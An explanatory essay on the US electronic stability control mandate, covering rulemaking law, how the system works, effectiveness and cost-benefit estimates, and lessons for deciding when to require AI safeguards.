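# When to require an existing safety technology: the stability-control mandate, other vehicle rules and AI safeguards

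## What a technology mandate is, and how stability control became one

A technology mandate is a legal duty to fit or apply a particular safety measure. Mandates brought seat belts, airbags, backup cameras and electronic stability control (ESC) to every new American car. ESC brakes individual wheels to keep a skidding vehicle heading where the driver steers. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US agency that writes vehicle safety standards, issued the stability-control rule in April 2007. It covers light vehicles, meaning cars, vans, SUVs, pickups and buses with a gross weight rating of up to 10,000 pounds.

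Carmakers had sold stability control since the 1990s, and by 2007 researchers in the United States, Europe and Japan had studied it using crash records, so regulators had ample evidence to start from. Lawmakers deciding what to require of companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) have a much shorter record.

A mandate is only one way to spread a safety measure. NHTSA also publishes star ratings for new cars, brokers voluntary agreements among carmakers and issues guidelines, none of which bind manufacturers. The U.S. Code's section on vehicle standards, *§ 30111. Standards*, bars the agency from basing an enforcement case on a breach of its guidelines unless the same conduct also breaks a rule.

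### Kinds of rule

NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems; Controls and Displays* (2007) followed the market by setting the minimum at what systems already in production could do. A technology-forcing rule instead demands performance that no product on sale yet delivers. NHTSA's airbag standard of the early 1970s, for example, required carmakers to protect occupants even if they had not buckled a belt or done anything else to protect themselves, and it set a final deadline of August 1975. According to *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation* (1972), the Sixth Circuit appeals court's ruling on that standard, one supplier was still working on what an inflating bag would do to a child standing near the dashboard.

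In *From Command and Control to Collaboration and Deference* (2017), the legal scholars Mashaw and Harfst applied "technology forcing" more broadly, to any innovation that manufacturers would not pursue on their own, even if the hardware already exists. Stability control does not qualify under either definition, because carmakers were fitting it voluntarily. The narrower definition is more useful for judging whether a measure is ready.

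A mandate can require an existing device to perform better than it does now. Automatic emergency braking, which applies the brakes when a collision is imminent, is already standard equipment on almost all new light vehicles in the United States. NHTSA's standard requires more than those systems can do: they must activate at speeds up to 90 mph and avoid hitting vehicles and pedestrians in a series of tests at rising speeds. On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline from September 2029 to September 2031 (*Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*). Its preliminary tests of 2025 models had found problems at high speed and in low light.

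Rules also differ in what they specify. An equipment requirement specifies the components or functions a product must have. The 2007 stability-control rule, for example, requires a system that can brake each of the four wheels separately. A performance requirement sets a result the product must achieve in a defined test. The airbag standard limited the forces on a dummy in a 30 mph barrier crash without mentioning airbags, although carmakers complained that nothing else could pass. A process requirement requires a company to assess, document, report or audit. Under the same stability-control rule, NHTSA can ask a carmaker for a system diagram and a written explanation of how its software deals with one kind of skid.

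One rule can mix these types. The stability-control rule contains all three because NHTSA could not find a track test that covered everything the system does.

### How a US vehicle rule is made

The agency's power comes from the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act of 1966 (the Safety Act), which Congress passed unanimously. The Act requires a standard to be practicable, meet a need for vehicle safety, and be stated in objective terms.

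NHTSA can start a rule on its own initiative, on orders from Congress or in response to an outside petition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *NHTSA's Authorities and Rulemaking Process* (2026). The agency drafts and publishes a proposal and invites public comments. It must consider those comments, and if they lead to changes the public could not have foreseen, it must publish the new version for another round of comments. It then issues the final rule with an effective date.

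NHTSA prepares an impact analysis alongside the rule. The one for stability control, NHTSA's *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis FMVSS No. 126 Electronic Stability Control Systems* (2007), counts the crashes the system might affect and estimates the deaths and injuries it would prevent. It also estimates the cost of the hardware and of the extra fuel a car burns to carry about two more pounds, and it has chapters on alternatives and on uncertainty. It measures costs and benefits against a baseline of what would have happened without the rule, including the systems that carmakers planned to install anyway.

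Rulemaking can take years. Between 2012 and 2015, Congress ordered NHTSA to issue 22 rules. By 2022, the Congressional Research Service reports, the agency had issued six of them, all after their legal deadlines. The stability-control rule went from proposal to final form in under seven months.

A carmaker that objects to a final rule can challenge it in a federal appeals court before anyone has tried to comply. NHTSA lost six of the ten such cases that Mashaw and Harfst count between 1968 and 1978. The airbag case is the most instructive of them because the carmakers attacked the standard on all three criteria, so the court had to explain what each one meant.

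The Sixth Circuit rejected the carmakers' argument that the practicability requirement limited NHTSA to devices that were ready to install. Under that rule, the court reasoned, the agency could never require an improvement that manufacturers had not already chosen to make, which was the situation Congress had passed the Act to end. The agency still could not demand the impossible or put a manufacturer out of business, and "practicable" covered economic as well as technical factors.

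The carmakers disputed the safety need for airbags, saying that belts protected people better. The court agreed that belts worked very well for people who wore them. But only 20 to 30 percent of people used a lap belt, and only 1 to 5 percent used a lap belt with a shoulder harness, so the court left the choice to the agency.

The carmakers won on the argument that the compliance test was not objective. The standard measured compliance with a crash-test dummy whose neck could be anything from very stiff to very flexible under the specifications, and the stiffness changed the forces recorded on the head. A model could therefore pass the manufacturer's test and fail the government's. The Sixth Circuit held that a compliance test must give identical results under identical conditions, and that instruments, not anyone's opinion, must decide the outcome. NHTSA had offered to disregard a failed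 government test if its investigators attributed the difference to the dummies, but the judges called that assurance "illusory". In a later case on the same standard, the court said it had declared the dummy provision invalid and sent the matter back to the agency.

A rule can meet every criterion in the statute and still fail because people will not put up with it. The ruling left in place an interim option, a device that kept the engine from starting until the people in front had buckled up. Carmakers fitted it to 1974 models, and drivers complained to Congress in large numbers. Congress banned the device that same year, over the protests of safety advocates who thought it might save ten thousand lives a year.

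In principle, then, NHTSA could require manufacturers to develop new technology as long as it had a sound test. Mashaw and Harfst argue that in practice it could not, because courts also wanted real-world evidence that a technology was feasible, and no such evidence exists for a technology nobody has deployed. On their account, these court defeats led the agency to turn from rulemaking to recalls. When it returned to writing rules around 2000, it mostly required equipment that the industry had already begun to install. They think people may have died because of this caution, and they point to the long delay over airbags. Mashaw and Harfst acknowledge that critics find no hard data behind the wider theory that legal review has suppressed rulemaking. Their description of the newer rules is easier to check, though, and stability control is the first case they give.

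### How stability control works

In ordinary driving, a car's heading changes in proportion to how far the driver turns the steering wheel, and drivers learn to rely on this without noticing. On dry pavement, the relationship starts to break down once sideways acceleration passes about half the acceleration of gravity. On ice, it breaks down much sooner. The car then turns too much or too little and responds late. A very skilled driver can often recover, but an average driver in a panic usually cannot, because the steering habits learned in normal driving no longer work.

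Stability control compares where the driver is steering with how the car is moving. Sensors measure the steering angle, the speed, the sideways acceleration and the yaw rate, which is how fast the car is rotating about a vertical axis. NHTSA gives the example of a car following a circle painted on a parking lot. If the car covers half the circle in ten seconds, its heading changes by 180 degrees, so its yaw rate is 18 degrees per second. Doubling the speed on the same circle doubles the yaw rate and quadruples the sideways acceleration.

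The arithmetic is simple enough for a computer to repeat continuously. For a car moving at speed v around a curve of radius r, the yaw rate should be v/r and the sideways acceleration v²/r. If a driver enters a left-hand bend with a radius of 100 metres at 20 metres per second (about 45 mph), the car's heading should change by 0.2 radians, or roughly 11 degrees, per second. The computer checks the yaw sensor's reading against that figure.

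If the sensor reads 20 degrees per second, the car is rotating too fast. Its rear tyres have begun to slide outwards and it is about to spin. Engineers call this oversteer, and NHTSA also calls it "spinning out". The system briefly brakes the right front wheel. The drag on that corner pulls the nose back to the right and stops the rotation.

If the sensor reads 6, the front tyres are sliding and the car is drifting towards the outside of the bend, however far the driver turns the wheel. This is called understeer, or ploughing out. The system brakes the left rear wheel, which swings the nose left into the curve. In both cases it also cuts engine power, and it can brake the other wheels to slow the car. A driver who swerves around an obstacle and then back into lane may need both corrections within a few seconds.

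Stability control turns a car by braking individual wheels because tyres close to the limit of their grip respond very little to extra steering, even from an expert driver, while braking a single wheel still produces a strong turning force. This makes the system especially useful on slippery roads.

Stability control cannot create grip, so a car that enters a bend far too fast will still leave the road, although it will drift off without spinning. The system also does not help a driver who has fallen asleep.

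Stability control helps prevent rollovers indirectly, by helping vehicles stay on the road, where they mostly avoid the hazards that trip them. NHTSA cites an audit of crash records from 1992 to 1996 in which about 95 percent of single-vehicle rollovers began when something tripped the vehicle, such as a kerb, soft soil or a guard rail.

### From option to requirement

Carmakers began selling stability control in the 1990s under a confusing array of trade names, including Electronic Stability Program, StabiliTrak and Vehicle Stability Control. NHTSA was then trying to reduce rollovers, which killed more than 10,000 people a year, but it was not considering stability control. It weighed a performance standard for rollover resistance, dropped the idea in 1994, and turned to consumer information instead. Congress first barred the agency from spending money to publish rollover data until the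 National Academy of Sciences had studied the question, then in 2000 ordered it to develop a rollover test to inform consumers.

The ratings appeared in 2001. NHTSA calculated them from the height of a vehicle's centre of gravity and the distance between its left and right wheels. Manufacturers responded by building wider SUVs, and the rollover rate of SUVs fell. But buyers still wanted tall, roomy vehicles, which limited how much manufacturers could reduce rollovers by making vehicles lower and wider. The ratings also left out stability control, even though it prevents rollovers by keeping vehicles on the road.

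Studies of stability control published in several countries between 2003 and 2005 pointed to large reductions in single-vehicle crashes. A transport funding act that became law on 10 August 2005 required the Secretary of Transportation to set "performance criteria to reduce the occurrence of rollovers consistent with stability enhancing technologies", with a proposal due by October 2006 and a final rule by April 2009. Congress did not name a device. NHTSA, which had already been studying stability control, looked at other technologies and found no evidence that they would meet the safety need.

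NHTSA published its proposal, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Electronic Stability Control Systems*, on 18 September 2006 and accepted public comments until 17 November. Carmakers, parts suppliers, safety groups and eight private individuals responded. Some of the individuals objected to the cost, thought the technology too new, or worried that it would take control away from the driver at the worst moment. NHTSA reports that nearly everyone else supported a standard but argued about the details.

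NHTSA published the final rule on 6 April 2007, two years ahead of the statutory deadline and with a faster phase-in than it had proposed. It declined to require roll stability control, a newer technology, because it had too little data to judge whether the technology worked. The phase-in began in September 2008. From 1 September 2011 every new light vehicle had to comply, except those that specialist firms finish or alter, which had another year. Mashaw and Harfst think the industry would probably have reached full adoption by 2015 without any rule, so the mandate's success is more doubtful than the technology's.

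### AI safeguards and the questions to ask of them

An AI safeguard is a measure meant to reduce harm from an AI system. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as alignment training, which is meant to make the model pursue the aims and respect the limits its developer intends. Others are separate from the model, such as a misuse filter, a classifier that checks requests and answers and blocks the dangerous ones. A content mark is a watermark or signed record that accompanies text, images, sound or video and identifies it as AI-made. The term also covers duties on the developer, such as submitting to an outside audit.

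Developers already use all of these, but that alone doesn't show that a law requiring one would resemble the stability-control rule, which spread a proven product, rather than the airbag standard. A product can be on sale without being proven, and emergency braking is on almost every car but still falls short of what a regulator wants. Five questions, which follow fairly closely from the three criteria in the Safety Act, help to tell the cases apart.

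1. Has anyone counted the harm? NHTSA had national records of fatal crashes and could estimate how many of them involved the kind of accident that stability control might prevent. Without a count of that sort, nobody can say how much safety there is to gain.
2. Does the measure work in use? A good result on a test track or in a laboratory is a reason to expect benefits on the road. It does not show how large they are.
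3. What does it cost? The bill includes money, but also false positives, when a safety system acts although there is no danger. Needless braking is one example, and refusing a harmless request is another.
4. Is it ready? Every company that the rule covers has to be able to supply the measure by the deadline, including those that have not used it before.
5. Can a regulator test compliance? Two competent testers examining the same product should reach the same verdict, which is where the airbag standard came apart, over the stiffness of a dummy's neck.

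## Measuring whether the technology works

Crash records alone can't show whether cars with stability control crash less per mile than cars without it, because the records cover only the cars that crashed and leave out how far everyone else drove. Even with mileage data, the comparison would have been unfair in the early 2000s. Stability control then came mostly on expensive cars, whose buyers differed from other drivers in ways that could affect their crash rates regardless of the system.

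### Comparing a model with itself

To account for the difference in buyers, NHTSA's statisticians made comparisons within the same model. They chose models on which stability control had gone from unavailable to standard equipment, and compared the last model years without it with the first model years that had it. They left out models that offered the system as an option because the records did not show which buyers had paid for it.

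In place of mileage they used control crashes, meaning crashes that stability control could hardly have affected. A car that another driver hits from behind at a red light is a good example. The more a group of cars is on the road, the more often this happens to them, so the count of control crashes is a rough measure of exposure. If the cars with stability control appear in 70 percent as many control crashes as the cars without it, they should also have about 70 percent as many rollovers. Any further drop is the estimated effect of the system:

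effectiveness = 1 − (rollovers with ESC ÷ rollovers without ESC) ÷ (control crashes with ESC ÷ control crashes without ESC)

*Updated Estimates of Fatality Reduction by Electronic Stability Control* (Kahane 2014) applied this formula to 58 car models, using the national census of fatal crashes from 1994 to 2011. The rollovers are "first-event" rollovers, in which a single vehicle turns over at the start of the crash or right after something like a kerb or ditch trips it. The control group consists of cars that, in a multi-vehicle crash, were parked, stopped or barely moving, were hit from behind, or were on a dry road with a driver who was not at fault.

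| Cars in fatal crashes | Without ESC | With ESC | With ÷ without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control crashes | 1,437 | 986 | 0.686 |
| First-event rollovers | 353 | 98 | 0.278 |

Dividing 0.278 by 0.686 gives an odds ratio of 0.405, which is a reduction of 59.5 percent (1 minus 0.405). If rollovers had fallen only as much as control crashes did, the cars with stability control would have had about 242 rollovers, but they had 98. The raw fall from 353 to 98 is 72 percent, but part of that is due to lower exposure, because Kahane selected the model years so that the data held roughly twice as many cases without the system as with it.

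The 95 percent confidence interval, which allows for chance in the counts, runs from 48.7 to 68.1 percent. Its width depends on the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts (1/98 + 1/353 + 1/986 + 1/1,437, or about 0.0147), and the 98 rollovers contribute more than two-thirds of that sum. The effect of any new safety device is hard to measure precisely in its early years because few equipped cars have crashed, especially if the device works.

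The method also credits stability control with anything else that changed on a model at the same moment. Kahane therefore used at most three model years on either side of the switch. From the rollover analysis Kahane dropped one car model and 19 of the 54 light-truck models, because they had gained curtain airbags designed for rollovers at the same time as stability control. (NHTSA counts SUVs, pickups and vans as light trucks.)

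Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists are a useful check because stability control should have little effect on them. The driver has usually not lost control before hitting a pedestrian. Kahane found 5.9 percent fewer of these collisions for cars and 10.7 percent more for light trucks, but neither change was statistically significant. A large fall would have suggested that something other than stability control had made the newer vehicles safer.

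### The evidence behind the 2007 rule

NHTSA had far less data than this when it wrote the rule. Its *Final Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2007) describes the agency's first study, from September 2004, which found that stability control cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by about 30 percent for cars and 63 percent for SUVs. It cut single-vehicle crashes of all severities by 35 percent for cars and 67 percent for SUVs. The data on fatal crashes came from the national census of fatal crashes, and the rest came from police files in five states.

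The sample was narrow. The cars were mainly Mercedes-Benz, BMW and General Motors luxury models, the few SUVs were certain Mercedes, Toyota and Lexus models, and there were no pickups. NHTSA acknowledged that the results might not apply to the whole fleet. The control group was also crude because it included all multi-vehicle crashes, even some that stability control might prevent. A separate regression for cars that accounted for the driver's age and sex and the vehicle's age and model gave similar results, which makes it less likely that a change in who was driving explains the effect.

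For the 2007 rule, NHTSA relied on an update with an extra year of data, seven states instead of five, and a control group much closer to the one Kahane used later. It found 34 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes for cars (90 percent confidence bounds of 20 to 46 percent) and 59 percent fewer for light trucks (47 to 68 percent). The estimated reductions in fatal single-vehicle crashes were 35 percent for cars and 67 percent for light trucks, and those in fatal single-vehicle rollovers were 69 and 88 percent.

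The "light trucks" in this sample were still only SUVs and a few 15-passenger vans, although the rule would also cover pickups and minivans. The update was still in peer review when NHTSA used it. The final version, Dang's *Statistical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC) Systems* (2007), came out that July, three months after the rule.

NHTSA compensated for these weaknesses by making cautious assumptions. It counted any effect that was not statistically significant as zero. The update had found 19 percent fewer fatal multi-vehicle crashes in which the driver of an equipped car was at fault, but the confidence interval ran from −2 to 39 percent, so NHTSA assumed no benefit. It also counted an 11 percent reduction in at-fault multi-vehicle crashes of all severities as zero, even though the bounds it printed for that figure, 4 to 18 percent, exclude zero. For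 light trucks it used a range from the much lower effect for cars up to the effect measured for light trucks.

The forecast of lives saved is then the number of deaths in crashes that stability control might prevent, multiplied by the system's effectiveness. NHTSA estimated that the rule would save between 1,547 and 2,534 lives a year once every light vehicle had the system. For the lower figure, it assumed that light trucks benefit no more than cars and that there is no benefit in multi-vehicle crashes. Both figures count only the lives saved by raising the share of new vehicles with stability control from 71 percent, which carmakers already planned to reach by the 2011 model year, to 100 percent. NHTSA estimated that equipping every light vehicle would save 5,319 to 9,611 lives a year compared with a fleet that had no stability control.

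The update also found that some early systems, which could brake only the front wheels, reduced run-off-road crashes of cars by about a third. Systems that could brake all four wheels separately reduced them by nearly half, a statistically significant difference. This is evidence for the rule's four-wheel braking requirement, though by 2007 no manufacturer still made the front-wheel type.

#### Studies from other countries

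Researchers elsewhere had reached similar conclusions from different crash records. The percentages in NHTSA's survey of their work vary widely, mostly because the studies counted different types of crashes. A German study of Volkswagen and Audi cars estimated that the system would prevent 80 percent of skidding crashes. A Swedish study estimated that it would prevent 16.7 percent of all injury crashes other than rear-end collisions, a much larger group that includes many crashes without skidding, and 21.6 percent of serious and fatal crashes. In Japan, Aga and Okada found that cars with the system had 35 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 30 percent fewer head-on crashes.

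A later Japanese analysis produced similar results. The U.S. Department of Transportation's *Results From the Survey on Effectiveness of Electronic Stability Control (ESC)* (2008) reports that the combined rate of single-car and head-on crashes was about 36 percent lower with ESC.

In the United States, the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research body that tests and rates cars, had found in 2004 that vehicles with stability control had 41 percent fewer single-vehicle crashes and 56 percent fewer fatal ones. The reduction in multi-vehicle crashes was small and not statistically significant. The University of Michigan estimated that stability control cut the odds of a fatal single-vehicle crash by 30 percent for cars and 50 percent for SUVs. Together these studies made it hard to argue that the American result was a fluke of the sample, though none would have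 settled the matter alone.

#### Simulator experiments

Crash records show that cars with stability control crash less, but they don't show the moment when a driver keeps or loses control. The University of Iowa studied that moment in a driving simulator. Each of 120 drivers faced three emergencies on dry pavement: a vehicle pulling out at an intersection, a bend that tightened unexpectedly, and a sudden gust from the side. Drivers lost control in 6 of the 180 runs with stability control switched on and in 50 of the 180 with it off, a reduction of 88 percent.

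On simulated wet pavement, with two more emergencies added, drivers lost control in 2 percent of runs with the system and 38 percent without it, but the number of crashes did not differ significantly. A warning sound that told drivers when the system was working made them more likely to leave the road, which they did in 15 percent of runs, compared with 7 percent for drivers who got no signal.

The 88 percent figure from the simulator is much higher than the 34 percent NHTSA measured for cars on real roads. This is expected, because the researchers designed the emergencies to provoke a skid, while real single-vehicle crashes include drivers who fell asleep or took a bend far too fast to make it. The simulator work is good evidence about why stability control helps, but it cannot show how many crashes the system prevents, because that depends on how many real crashes begin with a skid.

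### How the estimates held up

More crash data accumulated as stability control spread to ordinary cars. NHTSA's *Crash Prevention Effectiveness of Light-Vehicle Electronic Stability Control* (2011) estimated that the technology reduced fatal first-event rollovers by 56 percent for cars and 74 percent for light trucks. It also estimated that collisions with fixed objects fell by 47 percent for cars and 45 percent for light trucks. Kahane considered this figure for cars "implausibly high" and attributed it to a shortage of data. With two more years of crashes and slightly different categories, the estimated reduction in single-vehicle crashes other than first-event rollovers was 31.3 percent for cars and 45.5 percent for light trucks.

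Kahane estimated that stability control reduced all fatal single-vehicle crashes, excluding those with pedestrians and cyclists, by 37.8 percent for cars and 55.9 percent for light trucks. NHTSA's 2007 analysis had assumed similar reductions of 35 percent for cars and between 35 and 67 percent for light trucks. Kahane also found that stability control reduced cars' at-fault involvements in fatal multi-vehicle crashes by 16.1 percent, a benefit that NHTSA had counted as zero. This time there was enough data for the result to be statistically significant. The estimate for light trucks was also 16.1 percent, well below the 38 percent in the 2007 analysis. The early light-truck figures, which rested on the smallest samples, fell the most.

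The most recent evaluation, Webb's *Evaluation of Electronic Stability Control* (2025), finds that vehicles with stability control had a 47.7 percent lower risk of a first-event rollover, though the 95 percent interval is wide, from 16.1 to 67.3 percent.

| Evaluation | Rollovers counted | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|---|
| NHTSA, 2007 | Fatal, single-vehicle | 69% | 88% |
| NHTSA, 2011 | Fatal, first-event | 56% | 74% |
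| Kahane, 2014 | Fatal, first-event | 59.5% | 74.0% |
| Webb, 2025 | First-event, all severities | 47.7% (cars and light trucks together) | |

Webb's estimate, on the last line, measures something different from the others, so the column of figures doesn't establish a steady decline. Webb used a national sample of all police-reported crashes from 2013 to 2015, most of which killed nobody. The comparison group was every other kind of crash, rather than a control group of drivers who were not at fault. If stability control also prevents some of those other crashes, this comparison understates its effect. Webb also adjusted for travel speed, which was missing for about half the vehicles. An analysis of fatal crashes alone gave a higher estimate, though the difference was not statistically significant.

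Webb prefers the ratio of risks, whereas Kahane used the ratio of odds. The two measures give almost the same result here because rollovers made up less than 1 percent of the crashes. Webb's odds ratio of 0.516 means 48.4 percent lower odds, compared with the 47.7 percent reduction in risk.

#### Counting lives saved

Converting a percentage into lives saved requires estimating how many deaths did not happen. Suppose stability control prevents a share E of fatal crashes, and F people still die in vehicles that have it. Those F deaths are a fraction 1 − E of the deaths that would have occurred without the system, so the number of lives saved is F × E/(1 − E). In 2015, 1,411 people died in single-vehicle crashes of cars with standard stability control. Kahane's effectiveness estimate of 37.8 percent implies that the system saved 857 lives in such crashes that year. NHTSA's *Estimating Lives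 Saved by Electronic Stability Control, 2011–2015* (2017) also counts light trucks and estimates 1,949 lives saved in 2015 and 7,024 over the five years.

The count is conservative in that it leaves out multi-vehicle crashes and vehicles on which the system was optional, in which another 1,351 people died in single-vehicle crashes in 2015. It also assumes that deaths fall by the same percentage as fatal crashes, which nobody has measured directly.

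Kahane, in *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, used a broader model that also counts motorcyclists whom equipped vehicles avoided hitting. It estimates that stability control saved 1,362 lives in 2012 and 6,169 in total up to then. NHTSA's narrower count for 2012 is 1,225. Kahane calls this kind of reasoning "a leap of faith", because nobody can identify the particular people saved. All these figures measure the effect of the device, not the mandate, because they include every life saved by a system that a carmaker fitted voluntarily.

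### Two devices that did better in tests than in traffic

Stability control worked in the simulator and on the road. NHTSA wanted both kinds of evidence because of its experience with anti-lock brakes and the high-mounted brake light.

Anti-lock brakes release and reapply the brakes many times a second so that the wheels keep turning and the driver can still steer. NHTSA tested them on a track in Ohio between 1988 and 1991, and Kahane and Dang review the results in *The Long-Term Effect of ABS in Passenger Cars and LTVs* (2009). No vehicle swung out of line in 494 straight-line stops with four-wheel anti-lock brakes on. With them off, vehicles swung out of line in 72 of 88 stops on one especially slick surface. Anti-lock brakes shortened stopping distances by 14 percent on wet asphalt and concrete but lengthened them by 28 percent on gravel.

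These results were impressive enough that Congress told NHTSA in 1991 to consider a requirement. By the time the agency asked for public comment in January 1994, it also had crash data. Fatal run-off-road crashes, which better handling should prevent, had risen from 431 among vehicles from the last model years without anti-lock brakes to 463 among those from the first years with them, while control crashes had fallen from 1,021 to 858. The formula that gives a 59.5 percent reduction for stability control gives a 28 percent increase here. Fewer fatal collisions with pedestrians, and with other vehicles on wet roads, almost exactly offset this increase, so the net effect on fatal crashes was close to zero. IIHS found the same 28 percent increase in later data. In July 1996 NHTSA put off any requirement indefinitely.

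Some suspected that drivers did not know how to use the new brakes. Expert test drivers pressed the pedal hard and steered gently, but an ordinary driver might let go when the pedal vibrated, or steer too sharply. Safety groups ran campaigns to teach people to keep pressing the brake pedal. In data from 1995 to 2007, Kahane and Dang still found a 9 percent increase in fatal run-off-road crashes for cars, and a 34 percent increase on wet, snowy or icy roads. They had no convincing explanation for these increases.

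Anti-lock brakes reduced crashes overall by 6 percent for cars and 8 percent for light trucks. But a regulator who had relied on the track tests would have wrongly promised that the brakes would save lives.

This history also affects the stability-control figures, because every stability-control system includes anti-lock brakes. NHTSA measured the effect of adding stability control to cars that already had anti-lock brakes. For a car that gets both at once, Kahane and Dang multiply the two effects. Anti-lock brakes raise run-off-road deaths by 9 percent and stability control then cuts them by 36 percent, so the result is 1.09 × 0.64, or about 0.70. Together, the two technologies prevent about 30 percent of these deaths, compared with 36 percent for stability control alone.

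The high-mounted brake light, the third light in the middle of the rear window, had a better record before it became compulsory. NHTSA and IIHS had tested it on working fleets in real traffic. *The Long-Term Effectiveness of Center High Mounted Stop Lamps* (Kahane and Hertz, 1998) reports that taxis in Washington and New York and telephone-company cars in four regions had 34 to 36 percent fewer rear impacts with the light than similar vehicles without it. NHTSA forecast a 33 percent reduction and required the light on all new cars from September 1985.

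The agency's first evaluation, from the summer of 1986, found a reduction of 15 percent. Its next, using 1987 data, found 11.3 percent. Kahane and Hertz then analysed ten years of records from eight states and estimated 4.3 percent for 1989 onwards. The same method gave 8.5 percent for 1987, so some of the earlier decline came from differences between studies, but the fall from 8.5 to 4.3 percent is real. Farmer (1996), in *Effectiveness estimates for center high-mounted stop lamps*, had found a similar reduction, 5 percent, from insurance claims.

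The most likely reason is that drivers got used to the light, which stood out less once most cars had one. Even a well-run small trial could not have detected this, because its results would have included the effect of novelty. The light was still well worth its cost of about $14 per vehicle. Stability control is less prone to this problem because it acts on the car's own brakes and doesn't need to attract attention. Kahane reports that its effectiveness has stayed quite stable in follow-up studies.

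### Why gradual adoption mattered

NHTSA could measure stability control so well partly because carmakers had introduced it slowly. It reached BMW's large saloons in the 1998 model year and other models over the following 13 years. About 10 percent of new light vehicles had it in 2003 and 29 percent in 2006. Each model that switched was a small experiment. Because models switched in different years, a change in the weather, the economy or police reporting in any one year could not distort all the results.

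A sudden universal requirement would have made most of these comparisons impossible. Almost every car got the high-mounted brake light in the same model year, so Kahane and Hertz could compare only newer cars with older ones, and the mix of crashes changes as cars age. In Florida's 1987 records, cars from 1986, which had the light, had 7 percent fewer rear impacts than cars from 1985, relative to their other crashes, but 20 percent more than cars from 1980. The increase came from the difference in age. Rear impacts make up a smaller share of older cars' crashes, perhaps because these cars pass to younger and more aggressive drivers who hit other things. Kahane and Hertz had to estimate this age effect and subtract it before they could see the effect of the light.

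The same drift probably makes stability control look slightly more effective than it is, because older cars also have a larger share of single-vehicle crashes, and the cars without the system are older. The comparison covers at most three model years on each side of the switch, so the drift is unlikely to explain much of the 59.5 percent reduction.

Gradual adoption helps researchers measure a device's effect only if the device is introduced without other major changes to the vehicle. When NHTSA studied brake lights that used LEDs instead of ordinary bulbs, it found 17 models that had switched, but every one had changed its rear lighting layout or been fully redesigned at the same time. The agency concluded that the crash data probably could not support a firm answer about the effect of LEDs until some models switched to them without making other changes.

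Comparing vehicles with and without stability control is becoming harder. Every new light vehicle has had it since the 2012 model year, and the vehicles without it are disappearing from the roads. Webb used crashes from 2013 to 2015 in a report published a decade later, partly because more recent records contained too few of these older vehicles.

With roll stability control, which the 2007 rule left out, the problem was instead that too few vehicles had it. This extra function for tall vehicles such as SUVs acts when the vehicle is about to tip over on the road surface. It brakes one or both front wheels so hard that the front tyres lose much of their sideways grip. The tipping force drops as the vehicle straightens out, but the vehicle no longer follows the curve the driver is steering.

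A system that makes a vehicle run wide could send more vehicles off the road, where most rollovers begin. NHTSA expected that a system that intervened only when a rollover was nearly certain would do more good than harm, but it had no crash statistics to confirm this.

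## Weighing costs against lives saved

A device can save lives and still cost more than it is worth, so a regulator has to compare its cost with the number of lives it is expected to save. The hardware for stability control cost $479 per vehicle, but NHTSA estimated that its rule would add an average of only $58 to the price of a new vehicle, because most would have had some or all of the parts anyway.

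### What the 2007 rule cost

A contractor took apart the braking systems of ten models and priced the components, with a mark-up for fixed costs and profit. NHTSA used this work to estimate that anti-lock brakes cost $368 and stability control another $111. The most expensive item was the control unit for the anti-lock brakes, at $290. To add stability control, a car that already had anti-lock brakes needed only a sensor for yaw and sideways acceleration ($60), a steering-wheel sensor ($28), a slightly better control unit (an extra $18), and some wiring and a warning light.

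The prices are rough, partly because some carmakers listed every part down to the nuts and bolts, while others listed only the major new ones. On some models, a control unit that ran both stability control and the anti-lock brakes cost less than the older unit that ran only the anti-lock brakes, because the technology had become cheaper.

NHTSA then worked out how many vehicles would need each part, using the carmakers' own plans for the 2011 model year as its baseline.

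| | Cars | Light trucks |
|---|---|---|
| New vehicles a year | 8 million | 9 million |
| Would have both systems anyway | 65% | 77% |
| Need stability control only ($111) | 21% | 22% |
| Need both systems ($479) | 14% | 1% |
| Cost of the rule | $722.5 million | $262.7 million |
| Average per vehicle | $90 | $29 |

The rule's total cost is $985 million a year, or $58 for each of 17 million vehicles. About 45 percent of that pays for anti-lock brakes on the 1.2 million vehicles that would have had neither anti-lock brakes nor stability control. NHTSA expected the rule to burden four small American manufacturers most, but thought their luxury buyers would accept a price rise of 0.2 to 1.1 percent.

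### Cost per life and net benefit

NHTSA started with the $985 million, added $27 million for the extra fuel that heavier cars burn, and subtracted $309 to $436 million for the property damage and traffic delays that the prevented crashes would have caused. That left a net cost of $576 to $703 million a year.

These figures use a discount rate of 3 percent. Buyers pay for the hardware at once, but it prevents crashes over the life of the vehicle, and economists give less weight to benefits that come later. At 3 percent, $100 of benefit ten years away counts as about $74 today. At 7 percent, the other rate NHTSA used, it counts as about $51.

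NHTSA counted each injury as a fraction of a death. It valued preventing a death at $3.75 million and preventing a critical injury at $2.67 million, so a critical injury counts as 0.71 of a death. A minor injury, at $11,654, counts as 0.003. With injuries included, the forecast of 1,547 to 2,534 lives saved a year becomes 2,585 to 3,932 "equivalent lives", or 2,123 to 3,202 after discounting at 3 percent.

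The net cost is $0.18 to $0.33 million per equivalent life saved, or $0.26 to $0.45 million at the 7 percent rate. It is lowest under the most optimistic forecast, because preventing more crashes saves more lives and offsets more of the cost.

The $3.75 million includes medical, legal and insurance costs, but most of it reflects the value of a statistical life. Economists derive that value from what people will pay to reduce small risks, rather than to save a particular person. If 100,000 people would each pay $30 to remove a one-in-100,000 chance of dying, together they would pay $3 million to prevent one expected death.

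Once a life has a value, the net benefit of a rule follows:

net benefit = N × (V − c)

The annual net benefit is N × (V − c), where N is the number of equivalent lives saved each year, V is the value of each and c is the net cost of saving each. At a 3 percent discount rate, the less optimistic forecast gives 2,123 × ($3.75 million − $0.33 million), or about $7.3 billion a year, and the more optimistic forecast gives $11.4 billion. At 7 percent, the range is $5.6 to $8.9 billion. The rule's benefits would still have covered its costs if the cost per equivalent life saved had been eight times NHTSA's highest estimate.

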